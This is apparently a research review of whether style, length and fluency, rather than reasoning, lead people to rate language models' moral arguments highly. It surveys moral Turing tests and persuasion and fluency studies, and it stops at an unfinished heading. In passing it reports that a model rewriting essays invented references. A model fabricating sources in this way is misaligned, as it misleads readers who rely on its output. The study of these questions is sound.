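# Surface features that drive human judgments of machine-written moral arguments

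## What makes a moral argument good, and what is only surface?

A moral argument gives reasons for a conclusion about what is right or wrong, or about what someone ought to do. Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, can now write such arguments on request. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. In several of those papers, judges rated the models' moral reasoning as equal to or better than that of humans, at least in particular settings. These high ratings could come from the reasoning, the writing, or both.

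An example helps to separate them. Here is a short argument in plain words:

> Everybody has a right to life, including murderers. Executing somebody violates that right. The state should never violate it, so the state should never execute anybody.

And here is a more polished version:

> All human beings, including murderers, have a right to life. Executing a person violates that right. The state should never violate this right, so it should never execute anyone.

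The polished version is about twice as long, uses more formal phrasing, and introduces its conclusion with "it follows that", but it makes the same argument. Philosophers check this by standardizing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes as discarding repetition, digressions and stylistic devices, then listing the remaining premises and conclusion. Standardizing the two versions produces the same list.

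1. Every person, murderers included, has a right to life.
2. Executing a person violates that right.
3. The state should never violate that right.
4. Conclusion: the state should never execute anyone.

A surface feature is a property of the writing, such as length, layout or tone, that can change while the argument's premises and inferences stay the same. If readers think a polished version of the same argument is better reasoned, a surface feature has affected their judgment of the reasoning.

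### Validity, soundness and cogency

A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Validity does not require true premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; therefore, all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid but not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound one can too, so finding a flaw in an argument does not refute its conclusion.

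The death-penalty argument is valid in both versions, but people can dispute its soundness without making a mistake in logic. Someone who thinks murderers forfeit their right to life will reject the first premise, and someone who thinks the state may override that right to protect others will reject the third. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) discuss a shorter form of the argument, taken from a BBC website. They similarly observe that the logic looks fine and the language is clear, yet some people will not accept the premise about an inalienable right to life.

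Most everyday arguments do not aim at strict validity. Their premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and new information can defeat the argument. Philosophers judge these arguments by a looser standard, cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for drawing it. "Acceptable" means rationally worthy of belief, which is weaker than true. The philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair introduced these three criteria in the 1970s, and Blair argues in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that they still have a place in evaluating arguments, though in much-modified roles.

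Acceptability is a better standard for moral premises than truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is unclear whether moral claims can be true or false at all, and in practice people judge a moral premise by whether it is reasonable. For practical purposes, then, a moral argument with disputed premises is sound if those premises are defensible and support the conclusion. This mostly shifts the difficulty to deciding which moral premises are defensible.

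Researchers who score moral reasoning face this problem. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 (75%) compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues think that no set of correct answers exists outside extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Pooling their answers does not help much, because different methods give different results and the pooled verdicts may be inconsistent with one another. Only 27 papers (39%) scored the quality of the reasoning, and nearly all of these relied on human assessors.

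I would not conclude that nothing here can be scored.

Anyone can check whether the conclusion follows, whether the premises contradict each other, and whether the factual premises are true. If the argument had claimed that executions deter murder, crime statistics would bear on it. But the conclusion usually depends mostly on the moral premises, which human readers have to judge, so whatever sways those readers will also affect how good the argument is measured to be.

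### Where good writing counts as quality

Wachsmuth and colleagues drew on argumentation theory from Aristotle onwards to build the taxonomy of argument quality that later work in this area has used most directly. It covers how well an argument supports its conclusion (logical quality), how well it persuades an audience (rhetorical quality), and how much it helps settle a disagreement (dialectical quality).

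| Side | Dimension | An argument does well if |
|---|---|---|
| Logical (cogency) | Local acceptability | each premise is rationally worthy of belief |
| | Local relevance | each premise bears on whether to accept the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | the premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| Rhetorical (effectiveness) | Credibility | the author comes across as worthy of belief |
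| | Emotional appeal | it stirs feelings that open the audience to the arguments |
| | Clarity | the language is correct and unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression |
| | Appropriateness | the style supports credibility and emotion, and is in proportion to the issue |
| | Arrangement | the issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in the right order |
| Dialectical (reasonableness) | Global acceptability | the audience accepts both the use of these arguments and the way the author states them |
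| | Global relevance | it helps people to reach a conclusion on the issue |
| | Global sufficiency | it rebuts the counterarguments that one could anticipate |

The three headline dimensions and a score for overall quality bring the total to 15. The list includes clarity and arrangement, so a reader who prefers the polished death-penalty argument may be applying the taxonomy correctly. Credibility is a harder case. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) uses a simplified definition in which an argument has credibility if its reasons make the author "seem trustworthy and knowledgeable", and good prose alone can give that impression.

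Clarity is also arguably part of logic. Vague wording can hide a fallacy, and Wachsmuth and colleagues call clarity a prerequisite of logical appeal. Unstated premises and conclusions make it even harder to separate wording from logic. The BBC's version of the death-penalty argument leaves its conclusion implicit, and a rewrite that states it changes the wording but also gives readers something new to check.

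Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 texts from online debate portals on these dimensions, using a scale from 1 to 3. Among the 304 texts that all three experts classed as argumentative, cogency correlated with overall quality at .84. Arrangement correlated with overall quality at .59 and with cogency at .55. For clarity, the correlations were .45 and .41. So the experts tended to find better reasoning in better-organized texts. This may be because people who reason well also write well, because clear writing makes reasoning easier to notice, or because the experts' impression of the prose influenced their scores for the logic. The correlations fit all three explanations, and Wachsmuth and colleagues left the analysis of cause and effect to future work.

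The scores were also noisy. Even the two experts who agreed most reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only .51 for overall quality, .44 for cogency and .35 for clarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) later trained programs to predict 15 quality dimensions from an argument's text alone. They found that human assessors differed more from one another than from the programs, and that length bias in their corpus kept the results from being fully valid.

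The idea of a surface feature is still useful, because its definition does not depend on whether clarity is a virtue. A rater can fairly give the polished version a higher mark for clarity, but would be wrong to give it a higher mark for the acceptability of its premises, since the premises are the same.

### Four things that a study can measure

Perceived quality is how highly readers rate an argument. Agreement is whether they accept its conclusion. Attitude change is how much the argument changed their views, which researchers can establish only by measuring those views before reading or by including a comparison group that read nothing. Accuracy is whether the resulting judgment is right, and checking it requires an independent way of knowing the answer.

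Readers' agreement with an argument's conclusion, its effect on their attitudes, and their judgment of its quality can easily differ. A lifelong opponent of executions will agree with the conclusion of an argument against the death penalty, but reading it will hardly change their attitude. A supporter of executions may think the argument is well made and remain a supporter. In comparative Moral Turing Tests, judges say whether a human's or a machine's moral response is better without knowing which is which. These tests measure only perceived quality.

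In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, to write moral arguments that scored well on quality. The model itself was the judge, using a prompt that drew on the taxonomy above. Before training, its judgments of human-written arguments matched people's fairly well. When it reached the same verdict with the two arguments in either order, it chose the one people had rated higher 78.5% of the time. Training made the model more consistent on ambiguous dilemmas, where reversing the order of the options changed its answer in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy on a test of the morals of classical fables, which have accepted answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. No human rated the trained model's arguments, so the result bears only indirectly on human readers. Still, it is a reason not to assume that whatever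 raises quality scores will also improve judgment.

### Weighing reasons or relying on cues

The best-known psychological account of why people give an argument extra credit for its polish holds that they process persuasive messages in two ways. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo called these the central route, on which people think through the arguments, and the peripheral route, on which they respond to simple cues such as the speaker's expertise. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, drew a similar distinction between systematic processing and heuristic processing, in which people use rules of thumb, such as that experts can usually be believed. Rules of thumb save effort but are less reliable, so people who rely on them too heavily will accept some conclusions they would have rejected on inspection and reject some they would have accepted.

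According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), people are unlikely to process an argument systematically unless they are both willing and able to give the issue attention. They can process it heuristically without much knowledge, time or interest.

Chaiken tested the idea on 207 undergraduates, who read an interview in which a university administrator argued for an unpopular position. The administrator was either pleasant or rude about undergraduates, and gave either six arguments or two. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. Among students who expected to discuss something else, likability mattered and the number of arguments did not.

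The number of arguments may itself be a cue in this evidence, because a reader can notice that there are six arguments without thinking about any of them. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) avoided this problem by holding length and number constant. The researchers played 145 students a recording that gave eight arguments for a compulsory exam before graduation. The arguments were strong or weak, the report behind them came from a national commission or a high-school class, and the exam would start the next year or in ten years. The students rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones at 4.5. The researchers measured attitudes separately and found that argument strength had more effect on students who might have to sit the exam. The source's expertise significantly affected the attitudes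 only of students who would not have to sit it.

Petty and colleagues chose their "strong" arguments because students in a pretest had responded to them with mostly favourable thoughts. The experiment therefore shows that motivated listeners attend more to content that people like them find convincing. It does not show that they detect soundness. Both experiments also varied facts about the speaker, whereas this report is about the text. However, in a later chapter on the heuristic model, Chaiken included the surface and structural characteristics of a message among the cues that people may use.

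Even motivated readers can be influenced by surface cues. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* reports an experiment in which readers with an important task could set aside the credibility of the source when a clear message contradicted it. When the message was ambiguous, credibility also influenced them. Moral arguments often leave careful readers with considerations on both sides, so it seems plausible that cues still have some influence there, though this experiment did not test moral questions.

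*Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) proposes a "unimodel" with one route to persuasion instead of two. If this model is right, a reader who infers good reasoning from good prose is also reasoning from evidence, and what matters is how reliably good prose indicates good reasoning, which is called cue validity.

### Holding the content fixed

To test the effect of a surface feature, researchers can write two versions of one argument that differ only in that feature, such as length. Other people then restate each version as premises and a conclusion, to confirm that these match. The researchers randomly assign readers to the versions, conceal who wrote them, and ask readers to rate the reasoning, the writing and the conclusion separately. With enough readers, any difference in the average rating is the effect of that feature. Repeating the test with many arguments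 makes the result less dependent on the quirks of one, and including both strong and weak arguments lets researchers compare the effect of the feature with the effect of the reasoning.

Comparing human texts with machine texts does something else. Let Q(c, s) be the average rating of a text with content c and surface s, and let H and M stand for human and machine. The comparison yields Q(M, M) − Q(H, H), which splits into two parts:

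Q(M, M) − Q(H, H) = [Q(M, M) − Q(M, H)] + [Q(M, H) − Q(H, H)]

The first bracket is the effect of the machine's style, and the second is the effect of its content. Both contain Q(M, H), the rating of the machine's reasons written in the human's style. A study that collects only finished texts from each side doesn't measure Q(M, H), so it can't show how large either effect is.

Asking a model to rewrite a human's argument doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the model tends to change the content too. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several language models improve student essays and other short argumentative texts. The models mostly shortened the longer texts, lengthened the very short ones by about 40%, merged sentences and chose longer words. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model and the strongest they tested, sometimes added headings or bullet points. It also invented references in some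 texts that already contained references, and its rewrites had fewer sentences that a classifier labelled as premises, possibly because it had merged them.

The rewrite could leave weak reasoning in place. One student had claimed that GPS trackers might confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, and the model neither explained the point nor removed it. On a separate sample, two reviewers who did not know which text was which preferred Llama's version 79% of the time on average, though they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts. The rewrites changed length, vocabulary, layout and content, so the preference cannot be attributed to any one of them.

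## Do people rate machine-written moral arguments higher because of their style?

In blind ratings, readers have preferred a language model's moral arguments to those of university students, and later to those of a professional ethicist. Those experiments compared finished texts that differed in both reasons and style, so either or both could explain the preference. A few other studies provide evidence about which mattered.

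### How large the preference is

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. In each pair, a university student wrote one passage and GPT-4 wrote the other. GPT-4 was then the strongest model behind ChatGPT. Half of the acts were harmful, such as holding a passerby at gunpoint, and the rest only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The abstract reports 299 participants, but the analysis covers the 286 who passed the attention checks.

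Sixty-eight students in an introductory philosophy course wrote a few sentences about each act, and trained raters chose the best answers, partly by how much they agreed with them. The researchers took GPT-4's first answer. GPT-4 originally wrote much more than the students, so the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters. They also corrected grammar in both sets of passages, deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers, and varied the line spacing to make the passages look more equal. GPT-4's passages were still a quarter longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324.

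Participants did not know that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it when the researchers asked who the writers might be. For each pair, they answered ten questions, such as which passage they agreed with more, by choosing one passage or stating no preference. The table shows GPT-4's average lead, which is the number of pairs on which a participant favoured GPT-4 minus the number on which they favoured the student, averaged across participants.

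| Question | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs out of ten | p |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.96 | < .001 |
| Rational | 2.40 | < .001 |
| Agreement | 2.10 | < .001 |
| Trustworthy | 1.54 | < .001 |
| Virtuous | 1.17 | < .001 |
| Fair | 1.12 | < .001 |
| Better person | 1.08 | < .001 |
| Emotional (reverse-scored) | 0.34 | .056 |
| Biased (reverse-scored) | 0.21 | .046 |
| Compassionate | −0.01 | .88 |

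On the reverse-scored questions, a lead means that GPT-4's passages seemed less emotional or less biased. (The paper prints the bias figure as 21, which is impossible on this scale and must be missing a decimal point.) Because they ran ten tests, Aharoni and colleagues set the significance threshold at .005, so the differences in the last three rows are not statistically significant.

These leads are reliable but moderate. An average participant who chose a side on every pair would have picked GPT-4 as the more intelligent about 65% of the time and agreed with it about 60% of the time.

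Students answering a survey may not try very hard, so comparing machine-written advice with an expert's is a stricter test. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people, who weren't told that some of the advice came from a machine, rated GPT-4o's as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports no significant difference in nuance. In a companion study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by the older GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other participants.

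In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that someone who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that the columnist, Appiah, reached after long thought. His objection is a good reason not to infer moral expertise from the ratings, but they still show what readers preferred, and that preference needs explaining.

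### What the wording could explain

One pair from Aharoni's experiment shows the difficulty. In the gunpoint case, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, had wrong intentions from the beginning, and had robbed a hard-working person to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber used force and intimidation, that he violated the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that his plan to buy drugs perpetuated a cycle of addiction and harm.

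GPT-4's vocabulary is more formal than the student's, and a phrase like "further contributes to the negative consequences" adds length without adding a reason. But the content also differs: only GPT-4's passage appeals to a right, and the student asserts that the victim was hard-working, which the scenario doesn't support. A reader could prefer GPT-4's passage for its style or its content.

Aharoni and colleagues left the gap in length on purpose, because people rarely give a chatbot a word limit. Experiments that vary only length are needed to measure how much a quarter more text adds to a rating. They also acknowledge that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. They suggest that future studies match length more closely, or avoid style altogether by collecting moral responses as illustrations.

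In the table, GPT-4 led most on intelligence and rationality. This is some evidence that polish didn't simply raise every rating, since GPT-4 should then have led on compassion as well. But formal prose and good reasoning both tend to suggest intelligence and rationality, so the pattern doesn't show which of them raised the ratings.

GPT-4's lead was also larger for harmful acts (a median of 0.9 pairs out of five, averaged over the ten questions) than for breaches of convention (0.4). Aharoni and colleagues think GPT-4 may have justified its verdicts on harmful acts more impartially and with more nuance, which would be a difference in content. Another possibility is that its solemn style suits a discussion of robbery better than one about wearing a T-shirt.

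Readers could see differences in style. Once they knew that one passage in each pair came from a chatbot, 80% identified it more often than not. When asked how the passages differed, 70% selected word choice and 70% selected length. They named these cues only after learning about the chatbot, so their answers do not show that the cues had affected their earlier ratings. Most of these participants had also seldom used a chatbot, and readers with more experience might recognize such prose sooner and rate it differently.

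*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the original study, claims in its title that style drives the preference. It appeared in November 2025 in *Scientific Reports*, which had also published the original study. Its abstract summarizes what Aharoni and colleagues did and found, but gives no method or result to support the causal claim.

Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah. The Decoder reports that this could partly explain GPT-4o's higher ratings but was not the only factor. Positive wording is a fairly clear case of a surface feature, but moral wording is a less clear one because it can change the argument. An adviser who writes that a friend "deserves the truth", rather than that the friend "will want to know", has added a moral premise. The finding is also a correlation, and advice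 with more moral language may differ in other ways that readers like.

Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton professor who has run a similar comparison with Appiah, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. If so, asking readers whether they are responding to the advice or to its delivery will not help much, and researchers need to change the delivery and see how readers' judgments change.

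### Making the machine's text look human

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) put 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two models of the GPT-3.5 generation, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The hardest were personal dilemmas, such as whether to push somebody off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification.

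Another 230 people then judged about 45 answers each. They guessed whether a person or a machine had written each answer, with a small bonus for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its justification. Unlike Aharoni's participants, they knew from the start that machines had written some of the texts. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for text-davinci-002 and 71% for text-davinci-003. On non-moral dilemmas, they agreed more with the human answers. They had no clear preference on impersonal moral dilemmas and agreed more with the machine answers on personal ones.

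Readers took short texts, typos and the first person as signs of a human author. These effects were large with text-davinci-003, where the differences between averages were 1.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for typos, 1.7 for the first person and 1.8 for length. But the same cues mostly did not predict agreement. The only significant link was between agreement and first-person wording, in a third set of texts that the researchers had rewritten.

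The abstract, by contrast, suggests that length, typos, first-person pronouns and cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" all influenced both detection and agreement. In the results, this holds for the cost-benefit words, which predicted disagreement, but not for the other three. The results should take precedence because they contain the actual tests. Cost-benefit words are also hardly a surface feature, since they are usually part of the reason the writer gives.

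The missing correlation still does not prove that the cues had no effect on agreement. These readers took longer texts for machine-written and agreed less with texts they thought were machine-written, so longer texts should have received less agreement. Perhaps this effect was too weak to detect, or perhaps length also made a justification more convincing and the two effects cancelled out.

To test this more directly, Garcia and colleagues had text-davinci-003 rewrite text-davinci-002's justifications to look human. They told it to keep the meaning and ideas but use simple language, stay under 120 characters and make an occasional spelling mistake. They also gave it three real human answers to imitate. The rewritten justifications matched the human ones in length and typos. New readers found them harder to identify as machine-written but still did better than chance. On personal dilemmas,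 these readers no longer agreed more with the machine's justifications than with the human ones.

Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. This seems to conflict with another of their conclusions, that changing basic linguistic features does not affect human moral reasoning.

The result is also weaker than it looks. The machine's lead on personal dilemmas was significant for text-davinci-003 (d = 0.67), but the researchers rewrote the texts of text-davinci-002, whose lead was smaller and not significant (d = 0.31). There may have been no advantage for the rewriting to remove. Agreement differed significantly across the three sets of texts, but higher agreement with text-davinci-003 could explain that difference even if the rewriting had no effect.

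The rewriting changed the content of the justifications as well as their style. The model was instructed to avoid abstract concepts, and 120 characters leave little room for a principle or a second reason. If readers agreed less with the rewritten justifications, it may be because the rewrites contained less of the argument.

The original lead also may not reflect a preference for machine *arguments*, because half of the agreement score measured agreement with the yes-or-no answer alone. On personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing someone less often than the human writers did. Readers who were also reluctant to endorse a sacrifice would have agreed with the model regardless of its style. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate moral alignment from language.

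They also describe their results as a snapshot. The paper came out in August 2026, but they collected the data in early 2024, with models that were already old by then. Of their findings, they most expect the one about readers' beliefs about the author to carry over to newer models.

### Disagreeing with text that seems machine-written

Garcia's readers agreed less with answers they attributed to a machine, regardless of who wrote them. This was true in all three kinds of scenario when results for both models were pooled. The researchers explain this as favouritism towards one's own group. If they are right, a style that sounds like a machine could lower a text's ratings among readers who suspect a machine wrote it, even if it raises them among other readers.

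But disagreement may have influenced the guesses about authorship. The same person guessed the author and reported agreement, so someone who disliked a justification may have concluded that no human would write it. Researchers can test this by assigning the author labels themselves.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants. They judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, after reading advice that ChatGPT had produced in December 2022. The advice was for or against the sacrifice, came with or without its argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unspecified "moral advisor". The table gives the share of participants who judged the sacrifice right.

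| Named source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice had a large effect in every row. The effect looks a little weaker when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, but the differences between sources were not significant. Participants regarded ChatGPT as a lesser moral authority. Yet those who followed the advice found it more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT than to the moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included the argument). Krügel and colleagues suspect that participants were justifying a choice they had already made, and called the advice plausible because they could not credit ChatGPT with authority.

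*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found much the same with everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised his uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. The researchers gave 189 UK adults advice written by GPT-4o and credited it either to the model or to a philosopher with a PhD. The label had no significant effect on participants' own judgments or on how good they thought the advice was, but they rated the philosopher as more reliable, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

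In these two experiments, believing that a machine wrote the advice did not make people follow it significantly less. However, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, a Wharton study that imitated Appiah's style, found that raters preferred the machine's advice in 53.7% of dilemmas when the source was hidden and 47% when it was disclosed. People may plausibly, then, rate advice slightly lower when they know a machine wrote it. This cannot have affected Aharoni's ratings much, since almost nobody in that study suspected a machine.

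### Reasons that raise ratings without adding influence

Krügel's table also shows that advice with the argument deleted moved people's judgments about as far as advice that included it.

Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument than without one (3.95 against 3.29), and the same was true of the moral advisor's advice (3.76 against 3.12). But the argument did not change how much the advice influenced them. Krügel and colleagues infer that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any way out, whether or not it comes with an argument.

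Deleting an argument also shortens the text, so the gain in plausibility could have come from the reasons or from the extra length. Landes and colleagues addressed this in another experiment, with 663 UK adults. After talking with GPT-4o, participants read advice favouring the selfish option in a dilemma they had already judged. One version gave sensible reasons. Another made the same recommendation and restated the dilemma to fill the space. A third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

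The sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the filler did. On a 100-point scale, both groups moved an average of about 8 points towards the selfish option. The absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points the other way, a result that Landes and colleagues had not predicted and advise treating with caution. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. The sample could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.25 or larger, so the experiment may have missed a small advantage of sensible reasons over filler.

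Participants did, however, rate the advice highest for quality and trustworthiness when it came with sensible reasons, lower when it came with filler and lowest when the reasons were absurd. Their answers about whether the advice had good reasons behind it also differed sharply between versions. The versions were of similar length, so length cannot explain these differences. Readers were responding to content, at least when the contrast was as stark as sensible reasons against filler or absurd ones.

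The people who rate an argument highly may not be the ones it has moved. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related question with ChatGPT-5.5, a much newer model. Participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. All knew the study involved no deception.

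Participants found the chatbot's advice more convincing than the human advisers' (d = 0.91) and of higher quality (d = 0.89). They also found the chatbot itself more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92), and all four effects are large. But average donations did not differ significantly between participants who talked to the chatbot (£25.80), talked to a person (£28.30) or received no advice (£30.40).

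Style is only one of several possible explanations for those ratings. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, about eight times the human advisers' 64.5, whereas the lengths in Aharoni's experiment differed by a quarter. The chatbot also shared facts about the charity more often and was much more likely to give reasons for its recommendations. It was more agreeable too, with 87% of the chatbots explicitly or implicitly affirming what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the humans.

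The study may have found no difference in donations because the chatbot and the human advisers gave similar advice. When they named a sum, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so a more convincing adviser had little opportunity to produce a different result. The statistical evidence for no difference between the chatbot and no advice was also weak.

Chatbots can, however, change how much people give. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that an AI persuader raised real-money donations by 14.7 percentage points of a £1 bonus more than human canvassers did. Its task was to raise money, whereas Maier's chatbot was instructed only to discuss the decision. The people who spoke to the AI persuader rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might drive giving. The researchers warn that such uniform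 ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The same warning applies to any study that uses people's ratings of a persuader to explain why they were persuaded.

### How much can be put down to style?

Style clearly influences guesses about who wrote a text, but its influence on ratings of moral reasoning is much less certain. Landes's filler experiment shows that readers respond to more than surface features. It does little to explain Aharoni's result, because in that study both the student and GPT-4 gave reasons, and readers had to tell better reasons from worse ones.

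The researchers corrected typos and deleted stock openings such as "In my opinion", so neither is likely to explain GPT-4's lead. Length, vocabulary and sentence structure remain possible explanations.

To estimate their effect, someone would have to fill in a missing combination. In the notation of the previous section, Garcia's rewritten texts are the nearest thing here to Q(M, H), the machine's reasons in a human style, but the rewriting probably removed some of the reasons, and the readers reported agreement instead of rating quality. The opposite combination, Q(H, M), would serve as well. It calls for the students' reasons in GPT-4's prose. The effect of style would then be

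Q(H, M) − Q(H, H)

and whatever remained of GPT-4's lead would come from its reasons.

Measuring both combinations would be better still, because style may affect ratings of the students' reasons and GPT-4's reasons differently. Polish might help a good argument more, by making its merits easier to see, or a poor one more, by hiding its faults. The second possibility is the worrying one for someone who has to rely on these ratings, and none of these experiments tested it. On this evidence, style could account for most of a six-to-four preference or hardly any of it.

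## Does text that reads easily seem truer or more right?

Style could raise a text's ratings by making it easier to process. Many experiments have linked this ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, to judgments of truth. The evidence is fairly strong when the ease comes from having encountered a statement before, but much weaker when it comes from clear print. Five attempts to replicate a well-known result about moral wrongness all failed. Language models' arguments tend to be harder to read than people's, at least by the usual readability formulas, so ease of reading can't be the whole reason people like them.

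### From an easy read to a judgment

Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, review several decades of this research. On their account, ease affects a judgment in roughly four steps:

1. Something makes the text easy to take in. This may be a feature of the text, such as a legible font, simple sentences or points that hang together. It may also be something about the reader, such as being rested or knowing the subject.
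2. The reader feels the ease, usually as something mildly pleasant. In one experiment, people's smiling muscles became more active when they could easily recognize a drawing.
3. The reader interprets the ease, and the question at hand tends to suggest how. Someone deciding whether they have seen a sentence before will take ease as a sign of familiarity, while someone deciding whether it is true may take the same ease as a sign of truth.
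4. The interpretation feeds into the judgment, unless the reader notices that the ease came from something irrelevant.

Ease of reading is often good evidence that a text is true or right. Coherent arguments are easier to follow than muddled ones, and claims are easier to take in when they fit what a reader already knows. But people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source, so they may find an argument more convincing because its font is easy to read. Once they realize that the ease comes from the font, the effect goes away.

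The effect should be stronger when reading ease changes from one text to the next, because people notice changes more than what stays the same. In Aharoni's experiment, participants compared a student's passage with GPT-4's. If one was easier to read, that difference was more likely to influence them than if each participant had read only one kind of passage.

Schwarz and colleagues also expect readers to rely less on ease, and more on content, when the topic matters to them. Much of the evidence for this comes from memory experiments. For instance, participants asked to list many examples of their own assertive behaviour tend to rate themselves as *less* assertive than those asked for a few, apparently because the examples were hard to find. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias could account for all 200 significant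 results it analyses from such experiments, and that the only registered replication fits this conclusion. If so, there is less reason to think that caring about a topic makes readers rely less on ease.

### Clear print and truth

The founding experiment on print is Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half named a well-known city and half an obscure one. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out more than the green, yellow or light blue used for the others. Students judged the fainter statements true at chance level and the clearer ones true significantly more often than chance. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.13).

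Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported a larger effect in 2008 (d = 0.51) when the clarity of the print changed unexpectedly. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this effect in two online studies, one of them preregistered. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier. But neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected which statements they judged true. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

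The evidence for repetition has held up better. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate statements as truer when they have encountered them before. After a correction for small-study effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The effect varied a lot between studies, and repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

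A reviewer of that meta-analysis objects, in the published *Peer Review File*, to concluding that ease of meaning matters more than ease of print. Nobody has checked, the reviewer argues, that repetition and colour contrast made reading equally easy in these studies, so contrast may have had a weaker effect just because it changed ease of reading less. Repetition may also work partly by strengthening the links between ideas in memory, in which case its effect doesn't come from ease alone.

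The finding from the repetition studies applies only loosely to a moral argument read for the first time. A model's argument could still seem truer or more right if it uses familiar phrases, since common word combinations are easier to process. This is plausible because models are trained to predict likely text, but the repetition studies did not test it.

### Clear print and wrongness

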